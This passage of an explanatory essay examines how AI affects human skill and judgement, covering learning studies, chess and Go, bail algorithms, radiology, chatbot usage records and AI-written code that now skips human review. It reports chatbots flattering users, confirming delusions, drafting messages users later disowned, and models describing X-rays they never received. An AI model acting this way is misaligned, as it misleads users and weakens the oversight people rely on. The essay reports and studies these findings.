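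If these figures are right, experiments that last an afternoon greatly underestimate the harm. But the pupils chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves. Strömberg and colleagues have to assume that, without AI, the users' results would have followed the same trend as those of pupils who never used it. A boy who loses interest in school may start copying his homework from a chatbot and failing exams in the same month, and the comparison would attribute the failures to the chatbot rather than to his loss of interest. The estimated loss from five months of AI use also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

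Margondai and colleagues describe a much-discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. It found weaker connections between brain regions in writers who had more outside help. The study is weak evidence of any lasting effect because it has not passed peer review, and Kohrs and colleagues (2026) have published a critique of its analysis and reporting.

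### Calculators, computers and maps

People have worried about mental laziness since Plato complained about writing, but earlier tools mostly did less damage than their critics feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of calculator use in schools, one pooling 79 classroom studies and the other 54. Both found that calculators improved pupils' skill at arithmetic and problem solving. However, teachers can decide when pupils use calculators in class, so the results may apply more to AI that a teacher supervises than to a chatbot on a pupil's phone.

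The largest body of contrary evidence concerns older adults. Benge and Scullin (2025) conducted a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 participants and found that those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This finding seriously challenges the claim that digital devices damage the mind in general. It doesn't prove that devices protect the mind, because people whose memory is failing may stop using them. The participants also grew up before most of the technology existed, so the results can't show what happens to someone who never learned to manage without it.

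A healthy mind can also lose a particular skill. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. Such a person may get lost in her own town but still be as sharp as ever in conversation. Most drivers would accept that trade-off, but a hospital could not accept a radiologist who was unable to read scans, however good her mental health.

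Some argue that generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, will turn out differently. A calculator does the sum, but the user must still decide which sum to do and what to make of the result. A language model can take a customer's complaint to a bank, pick out what matters, weigh the bank's obligations and draft the reply. Fan adds that schools could respond to earlier machines by teaching the more demanding work that machines couldn't do, but pupils now hand much of this work to AI too. Psychologists have also found that people often remember more when practice feels hard, so a tool that makes the work easier may reduce how much they learn.

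The experiments show that AI can reduce what people learn from a task, but it remains a hypothesis that a generation of workers will end up less capable. People might again move to higher-level work and learn to judge by correcting AI's drafts, as an editor can have excellent judgement about prose without writing much of it. Fan argues that nobody can currently tell whether workers will become less capable. AI companies' records cover millions of conversations but not what the users could do without AI, while the studies that test people without it are small or cover a single setting.

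### A trial long enough to tell

A randomised trial could show whether people in a given job keep their skills. Researchers might assign trainee radiologists to work without AI, with a current model that shows its reading at once, or with the same model set to show its reading only after the trainee has recorded her own. They would test everyone without AI at the start and again after one and two years, using ordinary scans, scans of rare conditions and scans for which the AI's reading is wrong. A parallel trial with experienced radiologists would show whether people lose skills they already have. Fan proposes a similar programme, in which researchers would, with people's consent, link records of how they use AI to independent tests of what they can do alone.

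It would need many more people than most existing studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly

16 / d²

people in each, where *d* is a measure of the difference much like Hedges' *g*. Shen and Tamkin found a *d* of 0.74, which requires about 29 people per group, and they had 26. The difference in Liu and colleagues' second experiment was 0.20, which requires 400.

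Cheating would further raise the number of people needed. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If that happened in the trial, and AI affected those who cheated as much as everyone else, the measured difference would shrink from 0.20 to 0.13, and each group would need about 950 people. The share who cheat may be higher over two years, because people can easily use chatbots on their phones.

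Keeping useful software from doctors for two years could also harm their patients. Hospitals that plan to introduce it in stages could draw lots for the order and use those still waiting as the comparison group. The models would still be out of date by the time the results came in. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because governments need evidence before they act but it may arrive too late to be useful. Findings about people should last longer than findings about any one model, provided that whether people keep their skills depends on how much of the thinking they still do for themselves.

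The trial should also include a short refresher course before a final test. Radiologists who fell below their starting scores but recovered after a week's practice would only have been rusty, and a hospital could deal with that by scheduling practice. A loss that remained after the course would be much more serious. The scans the AI gets wrong matter most in this test. If radiologists who had spent two years with the AI caught as many of its mistakes as those who had worked without it, Bainbridge's worry would not apply to their job. If they caught far fewer, their right to overrule the AI would protect patients much less than it appeared to.

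## Fields where machines have long matched or beaten people

Chess players have lived since 1997 with machines that can beat the world champion, and some American judges have worked with computed risk scores since the mid-2000s. Go players lost their lead in 2016, and software has matched radiologists on some scans for almost a decade. These periods are much longer than most research trials on AI, for which two years would be long. The cases serve as natural experiments, in which researchers can compare what happened before and after a change they did not arrange. People still play, set bail and read scans. Whether they continue depends on why they have kept these roles and whether better machines would remove those reasons.

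### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. A year later he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, which allowed any mix of people and chess programs, or engines. For some years a person with an engine could beat a stronger engine playing alone. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament in 2005 against teams that included grandmasters. They were weaker players than their opponents but better at running the engines, because they knew which engine to trust in each kind of position and when to make it look further ahead.

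That skill was valuable because a program of the time could examine millions of positions a second and still misjudge a blocked position in which nothing decisive would happen for thirty moves. A person could foresee the trouble and avoid it. As engines improved, they made fewer mistakes, and a partner who overruled them was increasingly likely to replace a good move with a worse one. Organisers held few such tournaments after the 2000s, so it is hard to say exactly when the advantage ended. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines, almost all games between leading players now end in draws, so the human partner rarely changes the result.

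Human chess grew even though programs could beat the best players. Chess.com, the largest site for playing chess, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022. Accounts overstate the number of players, and many people signed up because of lockdowns or the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, but the strength of the programs evidently did not put them off. Engines may even have helped, since they give beginners free coaching and let spectators see at a glance who is winning.

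Tournaments forbid players to consult engines during games and punish those who do. Organisers can enforce this rule without losing their audience because the audience came to watch people compete. The furniture firm in the argument about disempowerment could not protect its buyer's role in the same way, because few customers who want a garden chair care who chose the supplier.

Computers could not beat top players at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, until March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances compared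 with the move the program would have chosen. The team included Griffiths, who argued that human minds owe their character to their limits.

The professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. They also played more moves that had never been seen before, and Shin and colleagues found that this novelty was now associated with better decisions. AI may have freed players from traditions about what makes a good move.

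However, the study used a Go program to measure how well people played. A professional who memorised an opening that such programs favour would score well without having become a better judge of unfamiliar positions. The study also had no comparison group of professionals unaffected by AI, so other changes in how players train could have contributed. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* accordingly says that AI "may have improved" human decisions. The late stages of a game would be a better test, because by then the players have usually reached a position that no program has shown them. If they improved there too, they learned something more general than a list of moves.

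Even so, the evidence from Go helps balance the evidence on deskilling. Professionals study with the program, play without it in public and for prize money, and can then use it to find their mistakes. Few offices give their staff this combination of practice and feedback. Lee still retired in 2019, and one reason he gave was the existence of a machine that could not be beaten.

People still play chess and Go, even though programs are already far stronger than any human, because they enjoy playing and others enjoy watching them. Human partners could once add to the strongest play because the programs had limits, but that contribution has nearly disappeared. Chess and Go also differ from most work in that nobody outside the game relies on the moves being right, whereas patients rely on a radiologist being right.

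### Judges and bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Most judicial decisions mix facts with values, but the law can make this one almost purely a prediction. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest for policymakers, the only legal basis for release decisions in New York City's less serious cases was the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court.

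Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose research the digest summarises, trained a program on the city's past cases to predict that risk, then simulated what would happen if courts released the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. The program could cut "crime", which in this study mainly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The choice between those benefits depends on values, much like the choice facing the two banks that agreed on the chance of fraud.

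Such a simulation is limited because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by comparing lenient and strict judges, whose defendants were alike because courts had assigned cases more or less at random. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with similar defendants releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. The program then picks ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten had missed court, 80 released defendants remain, 12 of whom missed court. The program has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

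The headline figures rely partly on estimates, because the program would release some people whom the judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated these people's likely behaviour from that of released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed people for good reasons that did not appear in the records, such as a threat shouted across the courtroom, these estimates would make the program look better than it was.

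Courts that adopted algorithms kept their judges, so the more practical comparison is between the algorithm and a judge who can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison for 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm gave points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, then converted the points into scores from 1 to 6. It recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for the risk of a new arrest. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people it would have jailed and jailed 12% of those it would have released.

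A judge might overrule the algorithm simply because she is more lenient than its designers, which isn't a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as she did. They used the differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose, again with invented figures, that judges who release 80% of the defendants below a certain score see 10% of those released miss court or get arrested again, and that judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The method assumes that the line continues in this way, though the results were similar when the researchers drew it differently.

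At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. With 83% of defendants released, that is roughly 750 extra cases over three and a half years. When they used their discretion, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges overrode it no better than a coin toss would have. Angelova and colleagues have since published the study in the Review of Economic Studies.

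The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They differed in how they used information it left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Meehl had allowed that a person can beat a formula by knowing a decisive fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg, and about one judge in ten in this city could recognise such facts.

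Angelova and colleagues warn that although they can estimate the share of judges who did well, their estimates are too imprecise to say reliably how any individual judge performed. A court therefore couldn't reliably use them to let only the better judges overrule the algorithm. Experience and politics didn't help identify those judges either. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

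Judges in this city generally made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The judges' extra information therefore did not necessarily come from meeting the defendant. The report included details such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, which the deliberately simple algorithm ignored. A newer program could read the same report, so the case for keeping judges because they know more than the machine is weaker than the results of the best six judges suggest.

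Judges still decide, and in this city they could overrule the recommendation for any reason, although the law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that many states use algorithms to predict this risk and that judges combine the predictions with their own discretion.

Their effective influence is harder to measure, because a recommendation can change a decision without giving the judge new information. In Angelova and colleagues' data, release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to jail. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that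 they reduce the blame judges face for mistakes, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, then soon went back to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the pressure altered whom the judges jailed without making them better at using the algorithm.

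The law keeps judges in place even though the algorithm already outperforms most of them, so better software would not remove them by itself. A legislature could remove them, or it could leave them their authority while someone else increasingly determined the outcomes. Whoever sets the score at which "release" becomes "jail" already influences thousands of cases without hearing any of them.

### Radiologists after Hinton's advice

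Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gives a lower 2025 average of $520,000, which was still 48% above the 2015 figure. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, so the real gain was much smaller.

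Hospitals kept training radiologists. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, and Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) puts the next year's total at 1,241. The share of posts filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of radiologists to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). Had hospitals followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would now lack those who started in 2016 and qualified five or six years later. Even with them, hospitals were short of staff in May 2026, with 7,469 posts advertised.

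Hinton later said he meant only the analysis of images. That makes his forecast more defensible, but a poor guide to the job, which involves more than analysing images. Some software beat specialists at reading images within his ten years, at least in tests. CheXNet, a model from 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

Test results were also a poor guide to how well software worked in clinics. Mousa describes an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. It did well in trials, the US regulator approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it to read about 74% of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics using the software performed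 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

The accuracy of newer models could drop by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied their training data. Most were built to detect a single condition on a single type of scan. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Better software could remove these limits.

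Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes models that examine the whole scan and draft a report on it. The company ran them on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. For each of 50 conditions, the models picked up findings that were missing from the original reports and that other radiologists confirmed, increasing the number of findings by about 40% on average. These are the company's own figures for a product the regulator has not yet authorised. As the mammography software showed, finding more does not always help patients. Radiologists still review, edit and sign the drafts. A competitor's software for drafting reports has also won a faster regulatory review, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

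### What else radiologists do

Even perfect reading of scans would cover only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, where radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advised other doctors, supervised examinations, taught trainees and sometimes spoke to patients. Faster reading can create more work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists became more productive, but doctors then ordered more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

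A rough calculation shows how far these two facts can protect jobs. Assume that reading takes 36% of radiologists' time and that all their other work grows with the number of scans. If AI halves the reading time, each scan takes 82% of the work it used to. If the number of scans then rises by 25%, which is how much caseloads grew between 2018 and early 2025, the total work is

1.25 × 0.82 ≈ 1.03,

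so hospitals need about 3% more radiologists than before. If AI does all the reading, the total is 1.25 × 0.64 = 0.80, and they need 20% fewer. The result also depends heavily on the 36%, which is old and comes from hospital staff. For a radiologist who works from home and spends 90% of her time reading, full automation would leave an eighth of the work even after the same rise in demand.

Radiologists' other tasks therefore protect their jobs only until AI can do those tasks too, and growing demand helps only while people still do part of the work on each scan. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expects doctors to use the time AI saves them for their remaining tasks until AI can do all of those as well. Some of those tasks involve physical contact with patients or dealing with a frightened patient. Others, such as checking whether a doctor has ordered the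 right scan, are paperwork of a kind that language models already handle well.

### Reading without a doctor

American rules distinguish software that assists a doctor from software that works alone. The maker of an assistive tool must show that it performs as well as one already on the market. An autonomous tool must also detect images it can't handle and leave them unread, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,094 radiology entries among the FDA's 1,430 authorisations of AI devices up to the end of 2025, but very few devices of any kind may work without a doctor.

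IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, may give a result without a doctor reviewing the images. It is only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with the disease, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. Automation may have gone further in European breast screening. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that in September the company Vara received certification in 32 countries for software that reports normal screening mammograms without direct review by a radiologist. Other outlets do not appear to have confirmed this. The software has to decide which mammograms are normal, and if it includes one that shows cancer, no doctor will look for that cancer until the next screening or the first symptoms.

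The best trial evidence is for the more cautious approach of using software alongside radiologists. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which software first sorted the mammograms by risk and only one radiologist read most of them. Screening with the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. A follow-up published in 2026 found no increase in cancers discovered between screenings. An increase would have suggested that the software had led doctors to miss cancers. The trial is evidence that screening can take less of radiologists' time, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so it did not test screening without them.

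Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, wants AI to read mammograms first, with radiologists seeing only the ones it flags. He said in 2026 that AI was already better than people at spotting breast cancer, and that his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* quotes a San Diego radiologist, Mohammed Suhail, who replied that this would immediately harm and kill patients. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Katz has to balance a budget and Suhail's profession is under threat, and the reports give no evidence from either that would settle the matter.

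Futurism also describes Stanford research in which some leading AI models passed medical tests on chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays, and explained in detail what they had supposedly seen. Like the models that rated news sites from their web addresses, they could score well without the evidence they were meant to examine. The research has not passed peer review, and it concerned general-purpose models, so it provides little evidence about specialised screening software.

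Payment and insurance rules also limit autonomous reading. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers now exclude diagnoses made by software alone, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The insurers fear that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR gets around these exclusions by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if they use it as the label prescribes.

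These barriers depend partly on AI's limits. If ten years of records showed that software made fewer costly mistakes than doctors, an insurer would have a reason to cover it, perhaps at a lower premium. But a rule that only a doctor's reading earns a fee can outlast the reason for it, especially if those who collect the fee defend it. Radiologists owe their position to several things, and the weakness of the software is the one that has changed most since 2016.

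### If the same system could do the other jobs

Engines, bail algorithms and radiology software each took on one task and left the surrounding work to people. A radiologist who reads scans faster can spend more time advising surgeons. A system that could do most cognitive work could also advise surgeons, teach trainees and check orders. Herpfer thinks the lesson he draws from radiology holds for most jobs in the medium run, as long as AI does not become AGI.

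People in these fields could also rely on the rest of the human economy. Chess fans pay for tickets and subscriptions with wages from jobs that engines can't do. The legislators who left bail to judges and the insurers who refused to cover software could decide for themselves whether to trust the machine. If a single AI system advised the hospital, the insurer and the regulator, all three could miss an error in its estimate of its own reliability. These three fields can't show how well independent checks would work in that situation, because each machine was built for a single task.

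The choice of fields also affects the conclusion. Chess, bail and radiology are famous partly because people still have a role in them, whereas machines replaced telephone switchboard operators. Courts have no competitors, and licensing and insurance protect hospitals from some of the pressure to cut staff. Social media companies have less protection. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of the decisions about whether to remove posts on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. These decisions involve plenty of judgement, such as whether a remark is a joke or a threat, but there are enormous numbers of them and a single mistake usually does the company little harm.

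People in these fields also had time to adjust. Chess players had years in which a human partner still helped the engine, and regulators approved radiology software mostly one condition at a time. A general system could become capable of many jobs within a few months. Approvals and contracts might still slow its spread, as they did in radiology, but workers would have fewer other jobs to move into. A radiologist who had lost her job to software in 2020 could have retrained in another branch of medicine, but that would have helped her much less if the software had been about to learn the other branches too.

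## Records of what people hand over to AI today

Unlike a chess engine or a bail algorithm, a chatbot will advise on almost any decision. The companies that run chatbots store the conversations for a time, and employers keep records of their staff's work with AI. These records cover millions of real requests, whereas most experiments involve a few hundred people and an artificial task. However, the companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check the results.

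### Personal decisions put to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* is the first large study of how often a chatbot could displace its users' own judgement. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, Claude's maker, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves the user with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really her own, or with actions that go against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead her, without her noticing, to rank jobs above wildlife when she would normally do the opposite. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but let the AI write a public comment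 that misstates her position. Losing a skill is not disempowering in itself by this definition, because someone who can't navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has satellite navigation.

A transcript seldom shows what a user values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for such distortion, which is not the same as harm. Similarly, whether a patient loses anything by relying on her doctor depends on whether the doctor acts in her interest.

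Anthropic's own models rated the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What could be distorted | What counts as severe | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
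| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human one. This is a weak test of the severe category, because a moderate case that Opus called severe would pass it. Small errors also matter a great deal because severe cases are so rare. The study's rate of severe ratings for distorted beliefs is 76 per 100,000 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50 of those 76 would be false alarms. The study also missed some real cases, since the first filter lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. *Who's in Charge?* warns readers not to treat its rates as precise.

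The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. An average over all conversations therefore understates the rate for people who ask about their private lives.

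In many of the relationship cases, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to a romantic interest, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. Users had asked for this help and rarely argued with the answers. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first.

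The researchers also looked for signs that something had gone wrong afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some in the second group had sent messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

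### What users thought of it, and whether it is growing

Users can rate a conversation with Claude thumbs up or thumbs down, and they rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore teach them to take over more of people's decisions without intending to.

Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the signs included expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice seldom praise it. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. They may never encounter anything that shows them the belief is false, whereas someone who sends a bad message to an ex-partner soon gets a reply.

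The researchers then tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 invented prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot, this model neither strongly favoured such answers nor reliably marked them down. Training on its scores alone would probably not solve the problem.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, particularly after May 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics.

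But users choose which conversations to rate, so the share showing potential distortion can rise without anyone becoming more dependent. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 500 complaints about simple failures and 20 cases of potential distortion, or 2%. If better models halve the complaints, the same 20 cases make up 2.7% of the remaining 750. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* mentions both possibilities and does not claim to know the cause.

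### What people ask chatbots for

For a later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those of about 639,000 separate users. In about 6% of these, the user asked for guidance on what to do in her own life. Health made up 27% of the requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

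The researchers again used Claude to rate Claude, and found that it was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or praise the user, in 9% of these conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Claude was more likely to give in when users objected to its first answer, so some people may have kept their own opinion and believed that an independent adviser shared it. Anthropic trained its next models partly on invented relationship problems of this kind. In a deliberately difficult test on such problems, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. The company also made other changes, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. The result still suggests that how far a chatbot takes over people's judgement depends partly on how its maker builds it.

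OpenAI has published records from many more users, though they reveal less about judgement. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had AI models sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI. The models classed 49% of messages as "asking", in which the user wants information or advice, and 40% as "doing", in which the user wants ChatGPT to produce something. In the other 11%, users only expressed a view or a feeling.

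Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's economic value lies mainly in helping people decide. But their "asking" category also includes questions such as who was president after Lincoln. For a narrower measure, they matched messages to the US government's list of work activities. "Making decisions and solving problems" accounted for 8.5% of all messages and 10.6% of work messages. It was also among the two most common activities at work in every occupation group for which they could rank two.

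People can hand over more judgement by "asking" ChatGPT a question than by having it "do" a task. In about two-thirds of the messages about writing, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they supplied. Someone who wants her resignation letter shortened has already decided to resign, whereas someone who asks whether to resign may let ChatGPT decide. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, where "asking" is still the largest category. This doesn't show that people hand over more decisions at work than at home.

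Only 1.9% of messages in the 2025 study concerned relationships and personal reflection, but consumers were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share would be about 50 million messages a day. OpenAI estimates that more than 5% of messages are about health care, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes patients entering their symptoms to decide whether to wait for an appointment or seek emergency care.

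These figures leave out much of the work people do with AI. By mid-2025, more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to a job, but employers often buy separate accounts for their staff. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which extends the series to September 2026, excludes those accounts and the company's programming agent, Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use.

### The decision outside the transcript

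Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs, it advises all of them to leave, and 60 do. If 55 would have left anyway, the chatbot changed five decisions. If only 20 would have left, it changed 40. The transcripts could be identical in both cases. Some people ask an adviser for permission to do what they have already chosen, and others are undecided until they read the reply.

The effect of asking a chatbot also depends on what the person would have done otherwise. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned also seeking help elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. Others said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. A tenant who would otherwise have guessed at her legal rights may understand her choices better after asking Claude, even if she accepts everything it tells her, but a man who used to talk things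 over with his brother may lose something by asking Claude instead, and the chat record would not show it.

A transcript also doesn't usually show what happened next. Anthropic analyses conversations one at a time, so it can't see whether a user returned a month later with the same problem, or stopped asking because she had learned to handle it herself. *Who's in Charge?* cites a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but gained no detectable lasting benefit to their well-being. Researchers could learn more by asking people to write down what they intend to do, before they consult the chatbot, and interviewing them some months later. But writing down an intention makes people think about it first, which would change the behaviour the study was meant to measure.

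### More code than people can review

Programming records show more of what happens to the work than chat transcripts do. A programmer usually submits a software change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. The records show who wrote the change, who reviewed it, how long this took and whether anyone later reversed it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had told them to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up by letting a larger share of pull requests skip human review.

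People reviewed over a third more pull requests after the mandate, but the number that no person reviewed grew much faster. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests per developer grew about 1.8-fold, so for every 100 before the mandate there would be 180 after it. People would have reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 122 of the 180, leaving 11 unreviewed by a person before the mandate and about 58 after it.

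The software did not obviously get worse. Developers merged about the same proportion of pull requests as before. Reversals grew 1.4-fold, more slowly than pull requests, so developers undid a smaller share of changes. Human review may have been unnecessary for many routine changes, or people may have missed more faults because fewer people were looking. Someone has to notice a mistake before reversing it, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

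When people did review AI-written changes, they had more to do. These changes had a median of 66 altered lines, against 41 for the others. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra work fell more on reviewers than on authors.

Surveys of developers describe similar pressure elsewhere. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI had led to more and larger submissions, and to authors taking too little responsibility for them. They said the resulting fatigue could lead reviewers to skim or skip changes. They also found AI reviewers useful, but those who used them reported no less difficulty keeping up. Most respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported a growing number of pull requests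 and saw careless AI-written submissions from newcomers as a problem. The surveys record what developers believe about the cause, and the company's data can't confirm those beliefs for other firms.

Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The column warns that these reviewers can end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for a system they could not really control. A senior engineer with 200 changes to approve in a day will have to approve most of them without checking them thoroughly.

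### AI companies' accounts of their own research

Anthropic has met the same limit in its own offices. It says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that human review of that code has become the constraint, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the time goes on a task that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

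1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

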